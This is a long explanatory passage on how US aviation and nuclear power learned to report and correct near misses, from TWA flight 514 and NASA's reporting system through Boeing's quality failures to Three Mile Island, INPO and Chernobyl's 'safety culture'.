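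In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to regulate aviation and run air traffic control. In December 1960 two more airliners collided over New York. FAA's *Douglas DC-8 and Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation* reports that the collision killed 128 people on board and six on the ground, making it the worst air disaster up to that time.

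According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the aviation industry and the military recognised the value of voluntary reports of incidents that stopped short of a crash during the Second World War, and the need for a national reporting system came up in the 1958 hearings on the FAA's creation. It took another 18 years to set one up.

### The warning before TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington National Airport. High crosswinds had stopped landings there, so the crew diverted to Dulles International Airport. The Boeing 727 was at 7,000 feet and 44 miles from Dulles when a controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. The captain told the first officer that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and they started down immediately. On that route, 1,800 feet was safe only after a point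 called Round Hill, much closer to the airport. The aircraft hit a mountain in cloud at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the pilots and the controller had each relied on the other to keep the aircraft clear of the hills. According to its report, *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the captain believed that if a controller with radar cleared him for the approach without an altitude limit, he could safely descend all the way. The controller expected the crew to follow the approach chart. FAA procedures classed the flight as a "nonradar arrival", which made the pilots responsible for avoiding terrain, but the FAA had not defined the term and nobody told the crew.

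The chart made the mistake easier to make because its side view of the approach left out Round Hill and the higher minimum altitude before it. Both appeared only on the overhead view, where the captain noticed a 3,400-foot minimum and decided, without asking the controller, that it did not apply to his route. About half an hour earlier, another airline's captain had received a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude, and accepted a radar-guided approach instead.

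Another crew had made almost the same mistake in October 1974, six weeks before the crash. They were cleared for the same approach and descended to 1,800 feet too early, but landed safely. When they went over the chart afterwards, they realised they had been at that altitude about 25 miles out. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies the airline as United.

United learned of this near miss because it had started a reporting programme that January. Pilots could report a safety problem without naming themselves or their colleagues, and the company promised not to punish anyone for what it learned. After the October report, United asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. It saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA or change its own procedures. It did send its crews a notice, which TWA's pilots did not receive. The notice warned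 that "cleared for approach" generally left pilots to work out a safe altitude themselves, and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before descending.

The FAA had several chances to act on United's warning, though the story is often told as if the warning never left the company. United's representative had contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles and came away believing that controllers would in future clear flights for the approach about 30 miles out and monitor them on radar when they had time. The US Air Force and TWA itself had also told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any such problem, but the NTSB concluded that the evidence did not support this. It listed the FAA's failure to act, despite knowing about the confusion for several years, as a contributing cause of the crash. Aviation therefore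 needed both a way to pass United's warning to other airlines and someone at the FAA who was required to respond to it.

Other hazards probably went unreported. The FAA had no formal system for reporting unsafe flight procedures around airports, and witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet because they feared punishment.

### Why the FAA handed the job to NASA

The FAA announced a reporting programme in April 1975, less than five months after the crash, and acknowledged that people might be hiding incidents for fear of enforcement. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days. It made exceptions for accidents, crimes, reckless operations, gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

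But the reports went to the FAA, which could suspend a pilot's licence. The agency promised anonymity only to people who asked for it in writing, and only as far as the law allowed. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) says most aviation organisations opposed the programme. They had taken part in an earlier FAA study of near collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data.

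The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports, because NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation and had no power to punish anyone. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975. Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members after minor changes, such as removing airlines' names from the database. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA's deputy administrator James Dow insisted on strong immunity despite a "significant bureaucratic battle". The Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating on 15 April 1976.

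The first three months of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System were encouraging. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports. About 99% of the people reporting gave enough detail for NASA to contact them, so they evidently trusted it with their names. NASA sent out 130 alerts and received 108 replies. In 70 of these cases, the FAA or another organisation had fixed the problem, was fixing it or planned to, though in 19 of them the work had begun before the alert arrived. Another 27 alerts had too little information, were wrong, or described something that turned out not to be a problem.

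One early alert concerned a misunderstanding much like the one that killed the people on flight 514. A controller told a crew descending towards Philadelphia to cross a certain point at 6,000 feet. The next controller cleared them to 5,000 feet, without meaning to cancel the earlier restriction. The FAA had already reminded controllers in March 1976 to repeat such restrictions or state that they no longer applied. After the alert, it issued another notice, and several airlines also took action.

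### How a report moves through the system

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and descends 1,000 feet too early, but notices and climbs back before anyone is hurt. The pilot can describe what happened on NASA's form, online or on paper. Controllers, mechanics, cabin crew, dispatchers, drone operators and members of the public can also report. Some airlines forward copies from their own reporting systems.

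NASA date-stamps the report, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are usually current or former aviation professionals, such as pilots and controllers. They first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, in both cases with the reporter's name still attached.

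The analysts then sort the remaining reports, group those that describe the same event, and choose some for detailed study. An analyst may phone the pilot to ask, for example, whether the chart was hard to read in poor light. The system is confidential rather than anonymous from the start because NASA needs to know whom to call.

The pilot's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. When the analysts have finished, NASA returns the strip to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. It removes other details that could identify the people involved, codes the report if it was chosen for the public database, and destroys the original, so it has no name to give the FAA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

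The FAA may still learn about the early descent from someone else, such as the controller. It can then investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The pilot must also prove that he or she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it, and the returned strip can help prove this.

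| Situation | What the FAA can do |
|---|---|
| It would know of an inadvertent mistake only from the NASA report | It cannot use the report against the pilot and never receives the name |
| A controller also reports the mistake, and the pilot meets all four conditions | Record a violation, but impose no fine or suspension |
| A controller also reports it, but the pilot waited a month to file | Impose a penalty, using the controller's evidence |
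| The pilot broke the rule deliberately, and a controller reports it | Impose a penalty, using the controller's evidence |
| The report describes an accident or a crime | Receive the report from NASA with the name, and use it |

A pilot's conduct can fail to count as "inadvertent" even when it was not deliberate. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, by a law firm, describes a case in which the NTSB upheld such a ruling, so the waiver did not apply.

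If the chart itself is misleading, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, using an alert bulletin for urgent hazards and a "For Your Information" notice for less urgent ones. NASA also discusses selected alerts with the FAA and others in a monthly call, but it has no authority to order a correction. In 2023, for example, NASA pointed out that a chart used by pilots and one used by controllers showed different directions for the same holding pattern. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and said it expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October.

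By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one alert for every 246 reports, compared with about one for every 11 in its first three months. Analysts may have become more selective, or many people may now be reporting known problems, partly to protect themselves. These numbers cannot be used to measure how often mistakes happen, because *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper, warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample.

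### The 1979 dispute over immunity

The original immunity was broader, and the FAA soon tried to end it. In March 1979 its administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would keep reports confidential but stop waiving penalties when the FAA had learned of a violation from another source. He said the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

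Pilots and controllers objected, and a congressional subcommittee held hearings. Its chairman, John Burton, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. John Winant, who chaired the system's advisory committee, cited a sample of about 3,300 FAA enquiries, of which only 175 matched a report held by NASA. These figures suggest that few people who broke the rules escaped punishment, though Bond was right that some did. He could not tell the subcommittee how many reports he expected to lose.

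FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) put a compromise into effect that June. A report had previously protected everyone involved in an incident, but now it protected only the person who filed it. The FAA could also continue its investigation and record a violation. In return, the agency wrote the ban on using NASA's reports for punishment into its regulations.

Reports to NASA increased after the immunity was narrowed. NASA was receiving more than 5,000 a year before the dispute, about 2,600 in March 1996 alone, and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. Growing air traffic and online forms must explain part of the increase, but people were evidently willing to report under the narrower immunity.

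### Flight data, airline programmes and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Pilots can report only what they notice. Flight-data monitoring catches some of what they miss by using the measurements an aircraft records on every flight, such as speed, height and engine power. Software compares these measurements with limits the airline has chosen. One crew coming in too fast may just have had a bad day, but if many crews do so at the same airport, the airline may need to change its procedures or ask air traffic control to let aircraft descend earlier. In a typical US programme, only a small group can link a flight to its crew, and if the pilots need to be called, a union representative calls them.

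A few European airlines were routinely monitoring flight data by the early 1970s. The FAA began a demonstration project in the United States in 1995, and in 2001 it issued a rule limiting its own use of the data for enforcement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made monitoring a standard for operators of large airliners from January 2005, about three decades after those first few airlines were using it regularly. Monitoring programmes are still voluntary in the United States.

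Airline reporting programmes developed from the same idea as United's. By 2001, British Airways had been compiling its employees' safety reports on a shared computer system for more than ten years (Duke, 2001, *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System*). American Airlines started the first large US programme of the modern kind in 1994, and the FAA published general guidance in 1997. A committee of airline, pilots' union and FAA members reads each report and agrees on a response, such as extra training for the pilot or a change to a checklist.

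These programmes can find problems specific to one airline, and the airline can fix them without waiting for a regulator. But if an airline keeps its reports to itself, other airlines learn nothing from them, which was the weakness that mattered in October 1974. According to NASA's paper, managers may also be tempted to suppress embarrassing information, and worries about legal liability can distort an investigation. By about 2002, most of the programmes supported sharing their reports with NASA.

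The Commercial Aviation Safety Team decides what to do with all this information. In February 1997, a White House commission set a goal of reducing the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years, and the government, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the team over the following year or so. Its analysts began with past crashes of one type, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground, and listed what went wrong in each. They then rated possible remedies by how well each would have worked in those accidents, how confident they were in it, and how relevant it would be in future. A second group considered cost and practicality. The team then chose a set of remedies, its members committed to carrying them out, and the team tracked the results.

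One of the team's early choices was equipment that warns pilots of terrain ahead. The FAA had required a simpler ground-warning device after TWA 514, but it mainly senses the ground directly below and may give little warning of a steep hillside. In 2007, 33 years after United's notice, the FAA and industry began pooling flight data and airline reports in a national programme so that the team could look for risks that had not yet caused a crash.

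### From ICAO's standards to US law

A safety management system brings these routines together and makes a senior executive accountable for them. Before an airline opens a new route, for example, its staff list the hazards, judge how likely and serious each one is, and decide what to change. Once flights begin, they use reports, audits and flight data to check whether the changes work. The airline also trains its employees and tells them what it has learned.

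ICAO's standards called on countries to require airlines to have such systems from January 2009. The NTSB had recommended the same requirement for the United States in January 2007, after investigating the crash of a Pinnacle Airlines jet, but when ICAO's date arrived the FAA had only a voluntary programme.

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The NTSB found that the captain had responded wrongly to a warning that the aircraft was about to stall. Congress passed a law in August 2010 that dealt mainly with pilots' training, experience and fatigue, but also gave the FAA two years to issue a rule requiring airlines to have safety management systems. The FAA published the rule in January 2015, about two and a half years late, and gave airlines until March 2018 to comply.

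On 26 April 2024, the FAA extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and certain aircraft manufacturers under its *Safety Management Systems* (2024). FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* gives several reasons, including NTSB recommendations, closer agreement with ICAO's standards and an order from Congress. Congress gave that order in December 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Charter operators must declare compliance by 28 May 2027, according to NATA's *Member Update*, and manufacturers that already held the relevant certificates have until the same date to put their systems into operation.

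Airlines also had to update their systems within a year. One change, listed in the FAA's *Significant Changes to Part 5*, expanded the definition of a hazard to include anything that could foreseeably cause an incident, not just an accident. The rule now covers near misses more clearly.

| Step in the United States | Counting from | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system, April 1976 | 1958 hearings | About 18 years |
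| NASA's reporting system, April 1976 | TWA 514, December 1974 | 16½ months |
| Airline rule, January 2015 | NTSB recommendation, January 2007 | 8 years |
| Airline rule, January 2015 | Colgan Air crash, February 2009 | Almost 6 years |
| Airline deadline, March 2018 | Colgan Air crash, February 2009 | 9 years |
| Manufacturer rule, April 2024 | First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | 5½ years |
| Manufacturer deadline, May 2027 | First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | 8½ years |

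The best dates for US aviation are 1926 for the first rule and 2015 for the requirement to have a safety management system, almost 90 years later. The first good evidence that detection worked is from 1976, when NASA's alerts began leading to corrections before anyone crashed. That evidence covers one national reporting system, not the safety management systems that airlines adopted later. Still, a useful part of the system was working decades before the law required all of it.

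Fear of punishment delayed reporting. Companies were also cautious about collecting data because a record of a hazard they had not fixed could be used against them in a lawsuit. Courts did not settle whether plaintiffs could obtain such records. In 1997 a federal judge gave limited protection to American Airlines' pilot reports in litigation over a crash near Cali, Colombia, but in 2008 another judge refused to protect Comair's reports after a crash in Kentucky. In 2012 Congress restricted the FAA's release of such data to the public, but plaintiffs could still seek it directly from an airline.

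The FAA also spent years relying on voluntary adoption. In its statement on the 2024 rule, the NTSB said a mandate was needed because few operators had joined the voluntary programmes, even though the FAA promoted them. Small companies had a reasonable objection, because parts of the system make little sense for a business with one pilot, who would be reporting hazards to themselves. The FAA exempted such businesses from some of the requirements.

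A helicopter crashed in Calabasas, California, in January 2020. Its operator had a safety management system, but the NTSB found that it had no documented policy or evaluations for checking whether its safety measures worked. Kent (2026), a blogger who teaches cockpit teamwork, reproduces findings, apparently from the NTSB, that the FAA did not follow its own safety management system and that the agency and aircraft operators did not share data effectively.

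### Boeing's systems on paper and in the factory

Boeing is a good case for examining the difference between having a quality system and using it. FAA rules already required aircraft manufacturers to run a quality system that controls nonconforming parts and includes corrective and preventive action. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing also committed to a safety management system, nine years before the FAA required manufacturers to have one.

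Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs with new software that could push the nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and switch off the motor moving the tail.

The Lion Air crash also followed a near miss. A different crew flew the aircraft the night before and had the same fault. A third pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew regained control by switching off the motor. But their written report left out that step and the continuous stall warning, so the mechanics and the next crew did not know how serious the problem had been.

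In 2017 Boeing's engineers had also found a related defect. An alert meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAXs. Boeing reviewed the defect and concluded that it did not affect safety and that the correction could wait for a planned software update. It did not tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. It is unclear whether a working alert would have prevented either crash, but the case shows that an organisation can detect, record and review an error and still leave it in place.

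The December 2020 law also set up a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel, which reported in February 2024, found that Boeing's written procedures followed ICAO and FAA frameworks but were complicated and kept changing, which confused employees. Senior managers and other staff also viewed the company's safety culture differently. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation, partly because the managers who set their pay and performance ratings could also end up investigating their reports. These findings place Boeing close to the calculative rung on Hudson's ladder of safety culture.

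By then Boeing had had another accident. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets nearby, and nobody had made the required record. Without that record, nothing prompted an inspector to check that the bolts were back.

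As with the leftover roll of labels in the drug plant, a worker made a mistake during a routine interruption, and the paperwork that should have revealed it did not exist. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts. It also blamed the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct nonconformances that had recurred in that process for at least ten years. Boeing's safety management system, which was still voluntary, had not identified and reduced the risk. The company had plenty of recorded warnings, so the weak point was corrective action. Boeing had changed the process several times without establishing that the changes worked.

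Boeing responded by adding training, simplifying its work instructions and reducing the work that staff finish out of sequence. It said in spring 2024 that reports through its internal "Speak Up" system had risen by more than 500% from a year earlier. Employees may have become more willing to raise problems, although the increase also followed news coverage of the missing bolts. In December 2025 Boeing bought Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the fuselage, which puts more of the work under one quality system.

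The FAA had meanwhile limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations around the time of the accident, including hundreds in Boeing's quality system. Later that month it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual aircraft to fly, and in October it raised the production limit to 42. These decisions show that the FAA saw enough improvement to relax some controls, but they are not direct evidence that Boeing now catches its errors earlier. As of late 2026, the deadline for Boeing's mandatory safety management system is about six months away.

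## How long did nuclear power take?

From June 1970, US law required the owners of nuclear power stations to run a quality assurance programme that found and corrected faults. The accident at Three Mile Island happened almost nine years later. Within nine months of the accident, the utilities that owned the plants had founded an institute to inspect them all. Changing the plants themselves took most of the 1980s. In 2002, workers at an Ohio plant with a good record discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of its reactor.

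### The 1970 rule

The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear power until 1975, licensed reactors and their operators under rules dating from 1956, but did much less to check how companies built the plants. Before 1968 it carried out few inspections during construction and gave its inspectors little guidance, according to *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (1984), by Altman, Ankrum and Brach of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded it. The Atomic Energy Commission began to check construction more closely after problems at several sites, including serious faults in materials that suppliers had delivered to the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey.

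A licensing dispute then forced the Atomic Energy Commission to write a rule. In 1968 a licensing board ruled that hearings for the Zion plant in Illinois could not continue until the owner presented a programme to assure quality and the commission had criteria for judging it. Staff drew up the criteria partly from requirements that the Department of Defense and NASA already placed on contractors, as the commission's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR Part 50* (1969) explains. The commission published a draft in April 1969 and the final rule in June 1970, as Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations.

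Appendix B has eighteen criteria, listed roughly in the order of the work, from organisation, design and purchasing through inspection and testing to corrective action, records and audits. The 1969 draft already required the people who check work to be independent of those who do it, and to have enough authority to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out.

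The sixteenth criterion, on corrective action, requires the plant's owner to promptly find and correct anything that harms quality, such as a defective part or a departure from a procedure. If the problem is significant, the owner must also find its cause, act to stop it happening again, and report all of this to the appropriate managers (Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50*). US drug manufacturers had nothing comparable until the FDA's advisory guidance of 2006.

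The rule has two gaps. It covers only equipment that prevents accidents or limits their consequences, so much depends on which parts a company lists as such equipment. It also contains little about preventing faults that have not happened yet. But NRC staff later compared the rule with the 2000 edition of ISO 9001 and concluded that nuclear suppliers using ISO 9001 would need extra requirements. The comparison is listed on the NRC's page *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*.

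### Why plants with the right paperwork were built badly

By the early 1980s, five construction projects had become notorious: Marble Hill, Midland, Zimmer, South Texas and Diablo Canyon. All had quality assurance programmes. At Diablo Canyon in California, engineers had used a mirror image of the correct drawing to calculate how some equipment would withstand an earthquake. They discovered the error in September 1981, days after the NRC licensed the reactor for low-power tests. At Zimmer in Ohio, the NRC fined the owner in 1981 over false quality records and harassment of inspectors. In 1984, the owner gave up on nuclear power there and converted the plant, which it estimated was about 97% complete, to burn coal.

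Congress ordered a study of what had gone wrong. Altman and colleagues examined six projects, some troubled and some successful, and tested independent audits at four sites. They concluded that the quality programmes had failed because of the managers who oversaw them. At several projects, the same managers had also lost control of planning, schedules, purchasing and contractors.

Inexperience was a large part of the problem. Some utilities had built coal-fired plants successfully and assumed that a nuclear plant would be similar. Nobody on their teams had enough nuclear experience to notice how much harder the job was. The constant design changes that regulators and engineers demanded during construction could overwhelm even competent managers.

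The utilities were also slow to see how serious their problems were. Neither they nor the NRC recognised the management failures behind the individual defects. For example, a quality department can record a hundred faulty welds and have each one repaired without anyone asking whether a contractor is hiring untrained welders. Important information was also progressively lost as it moved up to senior managers.

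The NRC accepted some of the blame. Its staff reviewed each applicant's description of its quality programme but did not adequately judge whether the applicant could carry it out. According to the study, the agency's quality work had concentrated on "form and paper" and neglected whether the programme worked and the finished plant was sound. The NRC was also slower to act on problems in construction than in operation, because an unfinished reactor posed no immediate danger. It could still refuse to license a badly built plant, but this was a form of final inspection, and the owner may have already spent billions of dollars by then.

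The study rejected stricter engineering rules as a remedy because more detailed rules would have made little difference to quality. Finishing more of the design before pouring concrete would have helped more. The NRC's staff recommended team inspections, regular audits by outsiders, and closer attention to whether managers were competent. They wanted utilities to use quality assurance as a management tool, not treat it as paperwork or a substitute for managing.

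This explains how a company can satisfy Appendix B on paper and still fail in the field. It does not show how much good the rule did, because Altman and colleagues did not try to measure the effect of quality programmes on safety and left out plants that were already running.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

The most serious accident at an American commercial reactor happened at a running plant, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had two reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox. In this type of reactor, water carries heat away from the core, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, controls the pressure, and a relief valve on top lets steam out if the pressure gets too high. Operators had no gauge for the amount of water around the core, so they judged it from the water level in the pressuriser.

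This method fails if the relief valve sticks open. As steam escapes, the pressure drops and water around the core begins to boil. The bubbles push water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rises even though the reactor is losing water.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rising and cut the flow within about five minutes, because they had been trained not to let it fill completely. Nobody closed a second valve behind the stuck one for more than two hours. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive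 material.

Operators at another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate the accident. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) describes how a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. They were luckier than the operators at Three Mile Island because their reactor was running at about 9% of full power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

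Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, understood the event's significance. Kelly had looked into it and discussed it with Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling systems. Dunn confirmed in his Kemeny Commission deposition that both were concerned before Kelly wrote anything. On 1 November 1977, Kelly sent several managers a memo suggesting that the company tell its customers when it was safe to cut back the pumps. A colleague, J. F. Walters, replied that the operators had acted correctly.

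Dunn tried next, writing to James Taylor, the licensing manager, on 9 February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He called the matter very serious and proposed new instructions, which he revised a week later. The staff who would have sent them to customers worried that running the pumps for longer might fill the system with water and damage other valves. In August one of their managers, Donald Hallman, put this question to Bruce Karrasch, who ran the department responsible for how the plant's systems worked together. The question was reasonable and fairly simple to answer, but Karrasch had not settled it by the following March, so the company had sent no new instructions.

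The Kemeny Commission went through these memos with Kelly, Dunn and Walters at a public hearing and entered them as exhibits. It concluded that Dunn's warning, written 13 months before the accident, "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the company had acted on it. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the commission found that the company had not told its customers about these failures or emphasised them in its own training. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately analysed how a rising pressuriser level could mislead operators, and both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had his work. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed for months for action on the events at Davis-Besse and finally met two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

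As with TWA flight 514, the lesson of an earlier near miss did not reach the next crew. But Babcock & Wilcox was a single company, so its warning did not have to pass between competitors. Each person who received it had some reason to think someone else would deal with it, and nobody had a deadline.

The quality rules of 1970 did not close this gap. The NRC's *Task IF Quality Assurance Expand QA List* records that several systems that turned out to be important at Three Mile Island were not on the plant's quality assurance list. Neither the relief valve nor the second valve behind it counted as safety-related, because each was excluded on the grounds that the other was there.

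The Kemeny Commission also harshly criticised the regulator, finding the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given overall safety its main attention. When a problem affected many plants, the agency labelled it "generic" and could then license the next plant without solving it. In *A Warning*, the commission wrote that many of the technical fixes other investigators were proposing were sensible but missed the basic problem, which lay in organisations, procedures and attitudes. It recommended replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator outside the agency's existing structure. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power.

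### An institute in less than nine months

Utility executives began planning a joint response within weeks of the accident, without waiting for the Kemeny commission to report. In December 1979, a little over eight months after the accident and about six weeks after the commission's report, they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its first president was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the world's first nuclear submarine. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. Some writers now want AI developers to imitate INPO.

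The institute's main tool is the plant evaluation. About every two years, a team of some 20 people spends about two weeks at each plant. Some are institute staff, and others are experienced employees on loan from other utilities. They watch operators in the control room and mechanics at work, follow jobs from start to finish, and compare what they see with the institute's standards. These standards are meant to describe excellent performance and go well beyond the legal minimum. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers and then with the utility's chief executive, who must respond with a plan. The next team checks whether the plan worked. The employees on loan also bring ideas back to their own utilities.

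The institute rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5, but does not publish the ratings or the reports. Managers are more likely to be frank with inspectors if they do not expect to read what they say in a newspaper, though the public cannot tell how strict the inspectors have been. The industry's chief executives do learn how every plant was rated, at a meeting each year where the executive of a badly rated plant faces the people whose respect matters most to them.

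Utilities also face financial pressure. They own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power after an accident. It insures only members of the institute and charges less for plants with good ratings.

INPO also took over the job of warning plants about events elsewhere, which Babcock & Wilcox had failed to do. In 1980, INPO and the industry's new safety analysis centre set up a system to screen event reports from every plant. Analysts look for events that could have led to something worse, work out the causes, and send the lessons to all members. For the most important events they add recommendations, and evaluation teams later check that each plant has carried them out. Under this system, an analyst would have read about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, and the operators at Three Mile Island would not have depended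 on the manufacturer to tell them about it.

### Why the plants took longer to change

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title comes from the utilities' belief that one more serious accident anywhere in the country could close all their plants. Each utility therefore had a direct interest in how well the others were run, which is unusual among companies in the same business.

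Rees describes an industry whose managers had mostly learned their trade in coal-fired plants. They saw a reactor as another way to boil water, tended to run equipment until it broke, and left the nuclear plant to its own staff. The institute recruited heavily from the Navy's nuclear programme, where officers followed procedures strictly and studied every small failure. Its evaluators were trying to replace the coal-plant culture with the Navy's, which took much longer than signing up members.

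In its first years, the institute had little power beyond persuasion, and a chief executive who disliked an evaluation could ignore it. Pressure on chief executives grew in the mid-1980s, when Zack Pate, another former naval officer, became the institute's president and the ratings became part of the chief executives' annual meeting.

The institute's influence was tested at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. The institute's teams had criticised the plant repeatedly for years, and the company had promised improvements that did not last. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then judged the company's recovery plans inadequate, and in January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's leaders that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry. Other utilities' executives backed him. The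 company's president and chairman left soon afterwards, and the plant restarted in 1989.

At Peach Bottom, private inspectors identified weak management years before the regulator acted, and they eventually helped remove the people responsible. But it took them about eight years from the institute's founding to show they could do this, and they succeeded only after the NRC had closed the plant. Rees himself stresses that the institute's influence depends partly on the regulator, because a utility that ignores its peers risks harsher action from the NRC. Altman and colleagues took a similar view in 1984, praising the institute's construction audits as the most thorough offered by any professional association but warning against using them as a substitute for NRC oversight.

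The institute's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes after Three Mile Island. The NRC ordered new training, equipment and emergency procedures, and stationed more inspectors permanently at plants. Rees relies mainly on interviews and documents, which are good evidence of how the pressure worked but weaker evidence of how many failures it prevented.

### Chernobyl and the origin of "safety culture"

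On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine during a test of its electrical supply. A group of experts reviewed the accident for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, and introduced the term "safety culture" in its report that year. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure nuclear safety comes first and gets the attention it deserves.

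The 1986 report put most of the blame on the operators, who had broken operating rules and switched off protective systems. In 1992, with better information, the experts gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Soviet engineers had measured this effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers told other plants about it and proposed changes, so this warning got further than Dunn's had. But nobody had made the changes at Chernobyl by 1986, and the operators did not understand the danger.

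The Chernobyl accident persuaded operators in other countries that they were also at risk from each other's failures. In May 1989, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow, three years after the accident and almost ten years after the American institute was founded. The association adopted the institute's methods, including peer reviews and the exchange of event reports, and brought Soviet and Western operators together before the Cold War had ended. Its peer reviews began in the early 1990s and were voluntary at first.

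American regulators were slow to adopt the new term "safety culture". The NRC issued a policy statement on it in June 2011, 25 years after Chernobyl. The statement sets out what the agency expects of plants, such as leaders who show commitment to safety and staff who can raise concerns without fear, but it is not a binding rule.

### How a corrective action programme works

Meanwhile, plants built the sixteenth criterion of Appendix B into a daily routine, which the industry calls a corrective action programme. For example, a worker who notices a white crust on a pipe joint writes a condition report, because the crust may be boric acid left by a slow leak. Operators add this mild acid to the cooling water to help control the reactor. A senior operator reads the report, usually within hours, and decides whether the equipment can still function. Managers then rank the problem by how serious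 it is. They may order a repair for a minor leak and record the event so that analysts can look for trends, while a team carries out the full cycle of corrective action for a serious one.

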